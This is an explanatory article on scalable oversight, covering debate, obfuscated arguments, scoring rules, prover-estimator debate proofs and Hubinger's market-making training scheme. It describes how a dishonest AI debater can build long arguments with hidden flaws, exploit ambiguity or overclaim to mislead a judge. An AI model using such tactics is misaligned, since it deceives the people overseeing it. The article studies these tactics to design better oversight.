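# Market making and logical-induction prices as alternatives to debate for overseeing AI

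## Debate, long arguments with hidden flaws, and prices as probabilities

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Developers commonly train a model by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, but once the model knows more physics or law than they do, it rewards answers that only look good. Several proposals address this by setting AI systems against each other, so that a weaker judge (a person, or a model standing in for one) only has to decide a small question. In debate, two AIs argue and the judge picks the winner. In market schemes, AI traders buy and sell claims, and their trades move a price that the judge can read as a probability.

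Evan Hubinger's market making is a training scheme for language models, while logical induction is a theory of how to price mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Like debate, both have to deal with long, wrong arguments whose flaw nobody can find.

### Recursive debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training game. They start with tasks a person can demonstrate directly, then consider tasks a person can't perform but can still grade, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. For harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for the grader to notice, so a second AI is needed to point them out. The second AI may allege flaws that aren't real, so the first AI needs a chance to reply.

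Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, even though nobody has listed every consideration about beaches, weather and fares. The judge has seen only one line through a large tree of possible arguments, but can treat it as evidence about the whole tree because each debater had an incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point. The scheme depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical question.

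Recursive debate makes the steering explicit. One debater splits a claim into subclaims that together imply it, and the opponent picks one to dispute. The first debater then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until the judge can rule on a subclaim directly. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, gives an example about counting primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and has to split that count into, say, five primes up to 10 and four between 10 and 20. The honest debater knows that there are only four primes up to 10, so disputes that half. The next split must again include an extra prime in one of its parts, and the debate ends on the claim that there are two primes from 6 to 10. The judge checks those five numbers, finds only one prime, 7, and rules against the dishonest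 debater. With a range of a million numbers, about twenty halvings would leave the judge a single number to check.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with a modest (polynomial) amount of computing time, watching debaters who play perfectly, can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a similarly modest amount of memory, however long it runs. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, works out how much work debate saves on a smaller scale. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps that no person can check, and each step takes 1,000 checkable steps to spell out. The full argument then has a million steps. In a two-level debate, the AI writes down its 1,000 steps, the opponent picks one, the AI spells out only that step, and the opponent picks one of the new steps for the judge to check. The debaters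 write about 2,000 steps in total, and the judge reads only the last one picked.

All of this depends on the opponent knowing where to point. The PSPACE proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so they always do.

### The human experiments

Barnes and her colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. The debaters, who stood in for highly capable AI systems, knew more physics than the judges and had thought harder about the problems, Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview. The team recruited lay judges from crowd-work sites, first Mechanical Turk and later Positly. Positly's workers often judged carelessly, so the team added a screening test. It admitted people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics criterion kept the gap in expertise that the experiment needed.

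The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

Early debates did not work reliably, even with smart judges who spent about an hour on them. In free text the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention elsewhere, so the team forced each round onto a single disputed claim. The dishonest debater then exploited ambiguity. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air bubble, and the debater meant whichever was safer for the step under attack. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent may question a copy of the debater saved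 at the moment of the original statement, a copy that does not know where the debate went next. (With humans, the team had to approximate this.)

Changing the debate rules did not solve the problem of arguments whose flaws the honest debater cannot find. Barnes encountered this problem while arguing both sides of a question about two pipes squirting water. She believed that, ignoring friction, both pipes had to squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But a series of plausible steps from the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, led to the conclusion that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this conclusion was wrong, but she could not identify the faulty step.

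In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often deliberately create an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that both debaters know is flawed, although neither can feasibly locate the flaw. As far as they could tell, they could build one for every physics question they had been studying. The debater starts with the answer they have to defend and looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and that would help their case if the judge accepted it. The debater asserts the subclaim, asserts that it implies the answer, and defends each assertion in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false premises that the false conclusion follows easily.

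An honest argument and an obfuscated one look almost the same to the judge. In both cases the argument is complicated, and one debater says the chance of an error is low enough to trust it, while the other says the chance is too high but cannot say where the error is. Every step of the honest argument holds up when checked, but so does almost every step of the obfuscated one, so a few spot checks will not tell them apart.

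Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to identify the dishonest debater. Length doesn't help, because honest arguments also grow long. With less than half of an honest tree filled in, Barnes and Christiano already had around 30 claims. On the smallest claims in those trees, the widest gap between the two sides was about 100% against 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest debater. They thought that was probably too demanding. A mismatch between the argument and the debater's real reasons doesn't identify the liar either, because an honest expert who relies on intuition also has to build a case that a layperson can follow, and that case may look nothing like the expert's own thinking.

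Hidden flaws greatly limit which arguments debate can check. In the 1,000-step example, an opponent who cannot say which step is wrong needs every step spelled out, which brings the argument back to a million steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can confirm only arguments that are small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to remain sound unless they contain many flaws.

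Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. They wrote a number of such arguments, reviewed them, and judged that a practised debater could learn to generate them. They did not publish how often the arguments fooled judges, and they had not systematically given the argument trees to fresh experts to see whether they could find the flaws. The logical case is stronger and rests on two constructions.

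### Two arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has identified. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate over whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a primality test, a fast procedure that can show that a number is composite without finding a factor. To prove that the test is reliable, the honest debater claims first that a certain lemma is true, and second that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, choosing X so that the two claims look equally likely.

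At least one of those statements is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which, round after round, would be able to factor the number. Splitting further makes false claims a smaller share of the total. Twenty rounds of halving give about a million intervals, and at most two of them contain a prime factor, so a random choice lands on a false claim about once in 500,000 debates. The dishonest debater can also make the same objection to the honest proof, claiming that some step is wrong without being able to say which.

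Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so failing to point out a mistake is some evidence that the proof is correct. They use the case as a simple illustration of the structure.

The picture depends on factoring being hard, and in early December 2026 it still is for numbers of this size. In September an Anthropic researcher set a new record by using Claude and idle graphics processors to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896, according to Ivezic (2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*), who still put the 2,048-bit number out of reach of classical computers. Google DeepMind's agents have since made 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper to attack but left keys of 2,048 bits and above secure (Kovacs, 2026,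 *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). November rumours of a fast factoring algorithm at OpenAI or Anthropic had no public confirmation by the 25th (The Defiant, 2026, *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors*). Anthropic's result of 30 November turned out to be a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which underlie some newer encryption (Aaronson, 2026, *Now It Can Be Told*). It leaves RSA intact (Ferreira, 2026, *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*). A large enough quantum computer could factor RSA-2048 by a method known since the 1990s, but nobody has built one.

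The second construction uses nothing but logic. A debater has to defend a false statement F. The debater picks some statement A that both sides consider 50% likely and asserts two things:

(1) A
(2) A implies F

If both held, F would follow. In logic an implication fails only when its first part is true and its second part false. Since F is false, (2) fails if A is true, and (1) fails if A is false. Exactly one of them is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The debater then defends (1) with a new 50% statement B, and (2) with another, C:

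(1.1) B implies A
(1.2) (B implies A) implies A
(2.1) C implies (A implies F)
(2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

Again each pair would be enough to establish the claim above it. Working through the cases shows where the error sits.

| If these are the facts | the only false step is |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | 1.1 |
| A false, B false | 1.2 |
| A true, C true | 2.1 |
| A true, C false | 2.2 |

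If A, B and C are independent, the four cases are equally likely and each step is 75% likely to be true. The trick can be repeated without limit by replacing any step S with two steps, "D implies S" and "(D implies S) implies S", where D is any statement that is 50% likely to be true. If S is true, both new steps are true. If S is false, exactly one is false, and D determines which. Each round therefore doubles the number of steps and leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, each about 99.9% likely to be true, but the conclusion is still certainly false. Every inference is valid, so a judge who looks for bad reasoning rather than a false premise will find none.

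### Why debaters began to state probabilities

In a long argument that may hide a flaw, an honest debater can say at most that each step is probably right. The rules therefore have to let debaters state probabilities, and have to score them. If the win goes to whichever debater gave the better answer, a model that learns to maximise its wins will learn to overclaim. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest probability of a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim proves true 98% of the time, and whenever it does, the dishonest debater's answer looks better.

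Their remedy was a proper scoring rule, a payment rule under which reporting one's true probability maximises the expected payment. A standard example is the logarithmic rule. A debater who reports probability q receives log q if the claim is true and log(1 − q) if it is false. If the real probability is p, the expected payment is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and setting its derivative, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), to zero gives q = p. With natural logarithms, the overclaimer gains about 0.02 on the honest debater whenever the claim is true, and loses about 5.3 whenever it is false. At odds of 98 to 2 that averages out to a loss of about 0.086 per claim. The overclaimer still wins most rounds and still ends up behind, provided that the training rewards the score and not the win.

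Scoring claims one at a time also misses how the claims relate to each other. Suppose the dishonest case rests on two claims, A and B, and the honest debater knows on other grounds that they cannot both be true, but has no idea which one is false. Asked about each separately, the honest debater answers 50% both times. Those probabilities are accurate, but they are consistent both with A and B never being true together and with their being true together half the time. A judge who multiplies them gets 25% for the pair, when the honest debater knows the probability is zero.

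Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters condition each answer on the earlier answers of the side making the argument. The honest debater now says that A is 50% likely and that B is 0% likely if A is true, so the product is zero, as it should be. The four logic steps above get 75% each when judged separately, which multiplies to about 32%. If each step is instead judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, they get 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%, and the product is again zero.

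Conditioning lets an honest debater assign coherent probabilities to the steps of an obfuscated argument, but it does not give the judge a step to check. The debater assigns 0% to the last step because it knows that F is false, which is the point in dispute. Later protocols, including prover-estimator debate, make such probabilities central.

### Shares, prices and settlement

A market expresses a probability as a price. Suppose a share pays 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. A trader who thinks the claim is 90% likely values the share at 0.90, so at a price of 0.60 they buy and expect to make 0.30 per share. A trader who thinks the price is too high sells, taking the price now and paying out 1 later if the claim proves true. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until nobody expects to gain from further trades. The price then works as a shared probability, as long as the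 traders have money to trade with, are not risk-averse, and trust the shares to pay. They also need someone to trade against, which can be an automated market maker (a formula that always quotes a price).

Overclaiming costs money here too. If a claim is 98% likely to be true but priced at 0.9999, a seller expects to make about 0.02 per share, which is a small reward if finding the error took much work.

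Markets are attractive for handling obfuscated arguments because a seller does not have to find the flaw. In recursive debate, an opponent who knows that F is false still has to choose a step to attack, and will nearly always choose a true one. In a market, if a clever argument has pushed the price of F to 0.70, the same opponent can sell F and expect to make 0.70 a share.

That profit depends on something eventually establishing that F is false. Settlement determines what a share pays, and some claims are much easier to settle than others. A share in "RSA-2048 has no prime factors" settles as soon as someone runs a primality test. A share in "RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X" may not settle until someone factors the number. Melting an ice cube with a bubble in it would settle the physics question. But the claims that oversight most needs to handle are ones like "this AI-drafted plan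 has no consequence its users would reject". There may be no test or proof that could settle such a claim, and no observation that could settle it before the damage occurs.

When nobody can check a claim, the judge's final verdict can settle the share, as it in effect does in Hubinger's scheme. Traders then earn money by forecasting the judge, so if an obfuscated argument would fool the judge, they profit by trading toward the wrong price. Without any settlement, a trader can gain only by guessing what other traders will pay later, and nothing ties the price to the truth. Whether prices can do better than debate therefore depends first on what determines if a share pays 1 or 0 when the claim can't be checked.

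## Proofs about debate over subclaim probabilities

In a recursive debate, an opponent who cannot tell which step is wrong will usually attack a true one and lose. Theorists have proposed two main ways to address this problem. One makes the first debater write out every step so the opponent can check them all. The other lets the opponent answer with probabilities and rewards the first debater for showing that those probabilities are inaccurate.

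### Writing out the whole argument

The first approach, doubly-efficient debate, replaces the all-powerful debaters of the PSPACE proof with honest debaters who need only polynomial time (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*). The first debater carries out the whole computation and writes down each step. The second reads the transcript and names a step that looks wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, an honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, but the number of questions the judge answers does not depend on T.

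The honest opponent can find any flaw in such a transcript by checking it line by line, which takes about as much work as doing the computation. Brown-Cohen et al. had in mind tasks like drafting a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and nobody wants to pay experts to read the whole document for each training example.

They also proved a version for judges who do not always give the same answer. The first debater attaches a probability to each step, for example a 3/4 chance that a human reader would find a clear methodological flaw in a particular study of caffeine and learning. If the opponent objects, human raters look at that study, and the first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. Small errors can add up over many steps, so the theorem assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz. In other words, changing each of the judge's probabilities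 by at most some amount changes the probability of the final answer by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgments then depends on K² and not on the number of steps, T. With the constants in the published protocol, however, even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples.

The main drawback is that the debater has to write out a full transcript. The theorems cover only arguments that a person could have checked by reading everything, given enough time. In the earlier 1,000-step example, the debater has to write out all one million smaller steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an honest debater could win efficiently when no transcript of manageable length exists.

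### The prover-estimator protocol

The same three authors introduced prover-estimator debate in June 2025. It goes back to splitting claims and following only one branch. Three new co-authors later found and fixed an error in the main theorem. The corrected version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, July 2026), also changes the condition under which honest arguments win.

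A debate of depth d concerns a yes-or-no question x with correct answer L(x), where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The prover, A, states an answer A(x). The estimator, B, gives a probability p̂_d that the correct answer is yes. A random draw then comes up yes with that probability, and if it matches the prover's answer, the prover receives a small initial reward of r^(d+1), where r is a fraction below 1.

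Rounds count down from k = d to k = 1. Each starts with a current claim and the estimator's probability for it, p̂_k.

1. The prover bets on the direction of the estimator's error. The bet A^k is +1 if the prover says p̂_k is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule, M_D, turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. It might require all of them to be true, or most of them.
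3. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, meaning a probability for each of the 2^q possible patterns of true and false.
4. A random draw from that distribution gives a pattern z^k. The prover receives r_k = r^k · A^k · (M_D(x, y^k, z^k) − p̂_k), where y^k is the list of subclaims, and the estimator loses the same amount.
5. The prover picks one subclaim to continue with. Its overall probability in the estimator's distribution becomes p̂_(k−1).

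In the last round, k = 0, the judge rules on the one remaining claim, and the prover receives A^0 times the difference between the ruling and p̂_0. If the ruling depends on details of the prover's underlying argument, a copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies those details, so the prover cannot adapt its argument to the branch it is on.

In the 2025 version, the estimator gave each subclaim a probability conditional on the earlier ones, as Barnes and Christiano had asked debaters to do. A joint distribution contains the same information. The stakes rise from round to round because r is below 1 and k counts down. With r = 1/4 and d = 2, the initial reward is 1/64 and the stakes are then 1/16, 1/4 and 1. In the forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) number the rounds upward and use an r above 2, so the stakes also grow.

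The payments work like trades at the estimator's price. A prover who bets +1 in effect buys r^k shares in the claim at p̂_k, and one who bets −1 sells them. The judge settles the shares in the last round, and the estimator's next set of probabilities settles them in earlier rounds. If the estimator prices a claim at 0.2 and then gives the subclaims probabilities that make the claim 70% likely, a prover who bought gains 0.5 a share on average. The estimator therefore has to be consistent from round to round and accurate in the last one, but it never has to choose which step to attack.

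### Winning without finding the flaw

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. It then gives a distribution over the subclaims in which exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so each subclaim has a 0.9 probability of being true. Every draw from this distribution makes the main claim false, which matches the estimator's probability of 0, and the prover earns nothing.

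The prover now has to choose a subclaim. If the judge ruled on it immediately, buying at 0.9 would earn 0.1 with probability 0.9 and lose 0.9 with probability 0.1, for an average of zero. Selling would also average zero. The prover can split the subclaim into ten more, hiding any flaw in one of them, but the estimator can then price each at 0.99 and the prover still has no profitable bet. If each split produces q subclaims, the estimator's price for a true subclaim is off by 1/q after one split and 1/q² after two.

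For the soundness proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended this to flaws hidden in any pattern. The estimator needs probabilities that the prover cannot tell apart from the truth. Let h(x) be the estimator's distribution over answers, and let f be any test from a family of small calculations that can consult the prover. The distribution is indistinguishable from the truth, up to a tolerance δ, if every such test satisfies

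|E_true[f(x, z, h(x))] − E_h[f(x, z, h(x))]| < δ,

where the first average uses the correct answers z and the second uses answers drawn from h(x). The prover's bets and its choice of subclaim are themselves tests of this kind. If no test can find an error, the bets earn almost nothing.

The proof builds such a distribution by online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a forecast through repeated small corrections. It starts by giving all 2^q patterns equal probability. Whenever some test can distinguish the forecast from the truth by at least δ, the method shifts the forecast in the direction of that test and adjusts the result to make it a valid probability distribution again. A known bound limits the tests' average advantage over T corrections to 3√(2^q)/√T. Since every correction requires a test with an advantage of at least δ, there can be at most 9 · 2^q/δ² corrections.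 For three subclaims and δ = 0.1, the limit is 7,200 corrections.

The finished estimator is a circuit that replays those corrections, with gates that can consult the prover. Its size is

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question and η is the total tolerance over the whole debate. One factor of 2^q comes from the number of corrections, another from applying each correction to every pattern, and the third from writing out the whole distribution. Against any prover, there is an estimator of this size that keeps the prover's average payoff V down to

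E[V] ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

with ρ = 1/r. Apart from η, the prover earns only from the initial draw, and only in proportion to how often its answers are correct. This soundness bound holds however badly the prover splits its claims.

Nobody can run the procedure in the proof, because every correction requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training would find one. The factor of 2^(3q) is also severe, rising from 512 for three subclaims to about a billion for ten. The bound is an average over questions, so the estimator may still do badly on some.

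The estimator also has to know what the prover knows. A commenter on the forum post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator could read the prover's thoughts or context. He wrote that a stronger prover may be able to steer through arguments in ways the estimator cannot defend against.

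### Stability, and why long chains lack it

An estimator that always answered "probably false" would never accept a bad argument, but no honest prover could win against it either. The completeness half of the theorem gives conditions under which an honest prover can win. It requires stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims must not cause a large error in the main claim.

Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let the estimator choose any distribution p in which each individual answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

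P[M_D(x, y, z′) ≠ M_D(x, y, z)] ≤ ρε,

where z′ is a pattern drawn from p. The errors may be correlated in any way the estimator likes.

Suppose the main claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. To overturn the majority, the estimator has to declare at least a quarter of the supporting studies wrong, which is a sixth of all the studies. If it chooses that quarter at random, each supporting study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the majority flips every time, so ρ = 4. If a fraction f of a large number of studies agree, ρ is about f/(f − 1/2). At 90% agreement it is 2.25. With only 50 supporting studies out of 99, overturning one reverses the result, so ρ is 50.

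A chain of q steps that must all hold has the highest ρ possible for a split into q subclaims, which is q. The estimator can treat exactly one step as false, with each step equally likely to be the false one. Each step's probability is then off by only 1/q, but the conclusion's probability is 0 instead of 1. Repeatedly splitting a proof in half doesn't avoid the problem. Each halving has ρ = 2, and a proof of a million steps takes about 20 halvings, which leaves the honest prover a guaranteed reward of about one in two million.

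A small debate with ρ = 4 and two splits shows why the protocol needs stability. Suppose the main claim is true. If the estimator honestly gives it probability 1, the prover receives only the initial 1/64. A dishonest estimator saves that 1/64 by giving the claim probability 0, and the prover bets that this is too low. To stay consistent, the estimator must then give at least one subclaim a probability that is off by 1/4 or more. The prover picks the subclaim with the largest error, say a true one given probability 3/4. The estimator can stay consistent again with errors of 1/16 in the next layer. The judge then rules that a claim given probability 15/16 is true, and the prover receives 1/16 at full stakes.

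Abandoning the lie earlier would not have helped the estimator. If it had given the first subclaims their correct probabilities, the prover would have won the whole gap of 1 at stakes of 1/16, so the estimator would have lost the same amount. That is four times the 1/64 it would have lost by being honest. But if each claim had depended on ten subclaims that must all hold, errors of 1/10 and then 1/100 would have been enough to stay consistent. The estimator would then have lost only 1/100 to the prover, less than it would have lost by being honest.

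The completeness theorem says that if the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it raises, and its splits are ρ-stable, then

E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, however much computing power it has. If each of the two conditions fails on a fraction γ of questions, the bound still holds on at least 1 − 2γ of them.

The two bounds together limit how often the prover can be wrong in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the prover commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other player will respond as well as it can. If the conditions almost always hold, an honest prover can secure an average payoff of about (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), while a prover that is wrong on a fraction γ of questions can get at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) plus some small tolerances. From these bounds, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium.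 To approach that equilibrium in training, they advise updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

The equilibrium result needs η to be as small as ε/ρ^(d+1), which multiplies the estimator's size by ρ^(2(d+1))/ε². Large q is also a problem. A majority of 99 studies is a good example of a stable argument, but the bound on its estimator includes a factor of 2^297. The proof works better for small majorities. If all three subclaims are true and two would be enough, ρ is 1.5 and the factor is 512, but few real arguments are likely to split into three subclaims at every level.

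### What independent evidence can do

The 2025 version used a different condition, (ε, ρ)-stability. If the probability of each subclaim, given the answers to earlier ones, changes by less than ε, then the probability of the main claim must change by less than ρε. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, an estimator who is 90% confident in each piece of evidence should be about 95% confident in the conclusion.

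Under that condition, independent evidence could make a fragile chain of reasoning stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a proof that a stable version of an argument exists whenever the claims at the bottom have enough independent pieces of evidence. The prover replaces each fragile step with a majority vote over several pieces, an error-correction method from John von Neumann. If the pieces go wrong independently, they rarely go wrong together, so the vote is usually right even when individual pieces are unreliable.

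The estimator's errors don't have to be independent. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support the drug, and the estimator gives each supporting study a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority flips in about one in 5,000 draws. But the estimator can instead assign a 39% chance to some random group of 17 supporting studies all being wrong. Each supporting study is still wrong in only 10% of draws, and the majority now flips in 39% of them. The old condition excluded such patterns because they move the conditional probabilities too far. The corrected condition limits only each subclaim's overall (marginal) probability, so it allows them.

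Majority votes inside a chain therefore no longer make the chain stable. Suppose a chain has w steps, each decided by a majority of many pieces of evidence. The estimator can pick a step at random and declare just over half of its evidence wrong. Each piece is then off by only about 1/(2w), so ρ is about 2w, compared with w for the bare chain. The revised paper drops the independent-evidence proof. Having a lot of evidence still helps when the main claim itself rests on a broad majority with a comfortable margin, as in the drug example.

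Independence becomes a safety requirement when the agreed rule M_D relies on it. Counting studies settles by definition whether most of them found a drug effective, but a majority supports the claim that the drug works only to the extent that the studies don't all share the same mistake. Suppose 15 studies are each 90% likely to be right. If they err independently, the majority is wrong about once in 30,000 cases, but if they all use the same dataset, it can be wrong one time in ten. The soundness theorem doesn't protect against a bad rule, because it assumes that correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the claim.

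Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 forum post published without review by specialists, takes up the same problem. Its author notes that the 2025 paper already conceded that questions to the judge cannot verify independence.

### Barnes's objection

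In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive schemes. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and thought the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post.

Jacob Pfau, who works on debate with Irving, asked Barnes why. He could see why she had learned little if she already knew that obfuscation threatened only completeness, but he expected most people who knew of the problem to find the result significant. He also wondered whether she thought the proof that a small estimator exists was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem. She said that anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is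 to accept a certain class of honest arguments while rejecting the obfuscated ones that resemble them.

In Barnes's RSA-2048 example, the honest proof that the primality test works and the dishonest list of factor-free intervals are both unstable, because each needs every step to hold. Barnes distinguishes them by the fact that debaters can quickly judge a proposed lemma but not an interval. Prover-estimator debate has no rule that uses this difference. It can handle a short honest proof, since 32 steps take five halvings and leave the prover a reward of 1/64, but her objection still applies to long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol cannot separate true from false arguments when the splits are unstable, and so rejects both.

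Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She said the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. As a reason to doubt this hope, she cited Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate a language without human translations to learn from, and may know things it has no compact argument for. The second hope is a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one.

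Irving agreed with her assessment. He wanted more experiments with human participants and new datasets designed to provoke obfuscation, since he thought most experiments after 2020 had been too weak to detect it. Pfau suggested a debate over whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, in which only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what mathematicians find natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

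For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by having a proof checker such as Lean verify the precise steps and leaving only the fuzzier, empirical subclaims to debate. That would work for RSA-2048, where the honest proof is formal, but it would not have helped Barnes with her question about the two water pipes, because much of the difficulty was in deciding which physical principles applied.

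### Later protocols

Theorists have since studied what the judge has to do, whether debate needs a second AI, and whether the estimator needs probabilities. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate the judge must read. If a logic circuit can compute the answer, the judge must read at most about log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. For a million gates that is 23 bits, most of which identify the gate the opponent disputes. But this result again assumes all-powerful debaters, who always know which gate is wrong, so it does not help with obfuscation.

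Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, removed the second debater. They object that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. In one of their settings, the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgments behind it are wrong. The judge can then spot-check a number of judgments roughly proportional to 1/ε, while an interactive proof covers the mechanical part of the computation. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method of this kind works for every computation. The obstacle is again fragile arguments, because the judge has to check every judgment when the answer depends on all of them being right.

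*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the estimator with a debater that does not estimate whether any subclaim is true. The first debater splits the claim and states an answer for each subclaim. The second can win at once by showing that the split is more sensitive than an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with weights calculated from the rule M_D. If the first debater says that two-thirds of the studies support a claim when at most half do, at least a sixth of all studies must have false answers. A random pick among the supposedly supporting studies will then hit a false answer at least a quarter of the time.

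Over d levels, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repeated debates give a 99% chance of catching it. The full tree, with 99 studies at each split, has about 9.5 billion endpoints. This guarantee holds for each question, while the prover-estimator theorem's holds only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. Their condition on splits, which they call bounded fractional block sensitivity, is exactly the corrected ρ-stability. So for arguments that are stable enough, random sampling can replace the estimator's probabilities.

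They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can learn the judge's opinions only by asking questions. Suppose the judge and an honest assistant can see the whole tree and ask m questions in total. If each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is a false version of the argument that they can distinguish from the true one with an advantage of at most m/ρ^d. A chain in which every step must hold therefore needs about as many questions as it has steps.

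The same limit would apply to a market whose traders could learn about the subclaims only from the judge's rulings. The theorem doesn't cover traders who can test the main claim another way, such as by running a primality test.

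## Market making: how it works and how traders could game it

In market making, the judge's final opinion settles every claim. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Hubinger proposed training two language models side by side. One, the predictor, forecasts what the judge will end up believing about a question, and the other, the adversary, writes arguments that would change the forecast. Hubinger hoped that once no argument changed the forecast, it would match what the judge would believe after hearing everything relevant. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh generalised the scheme in 2026.

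### The training procedure

In the simplest version the question has a yes-or-no answer, and training on it runs as follows.

1. The predictor, M, reads the question and any arguments written so far. It states p_t, its forecast of the probability that the judge will finally give to "yes".
2. The adversary, Adv, writes the argument that it expects to move the forecast furthest, in either direction. It can query the predictor, so it can try out arguments before choosing one.
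3. The predictor reads the new argument and forecasts again.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops moving or they run out of rounds.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*.

Each forecast then costs the predictor

L_M,t = −p* log p_t − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_t),

and each argument costs the adversary

L_Adv,t = −|p_(t+1) − p_t|.

Training reduces both losses, so the adversary gains more the further the forecast moves. The predictor's loss is the logarithmic scoring rule, applied to the judge's verdict instead of the truth. The best forecast is p*, or the average of the possible verdicts if the predictor is unsure what the verdict will be.

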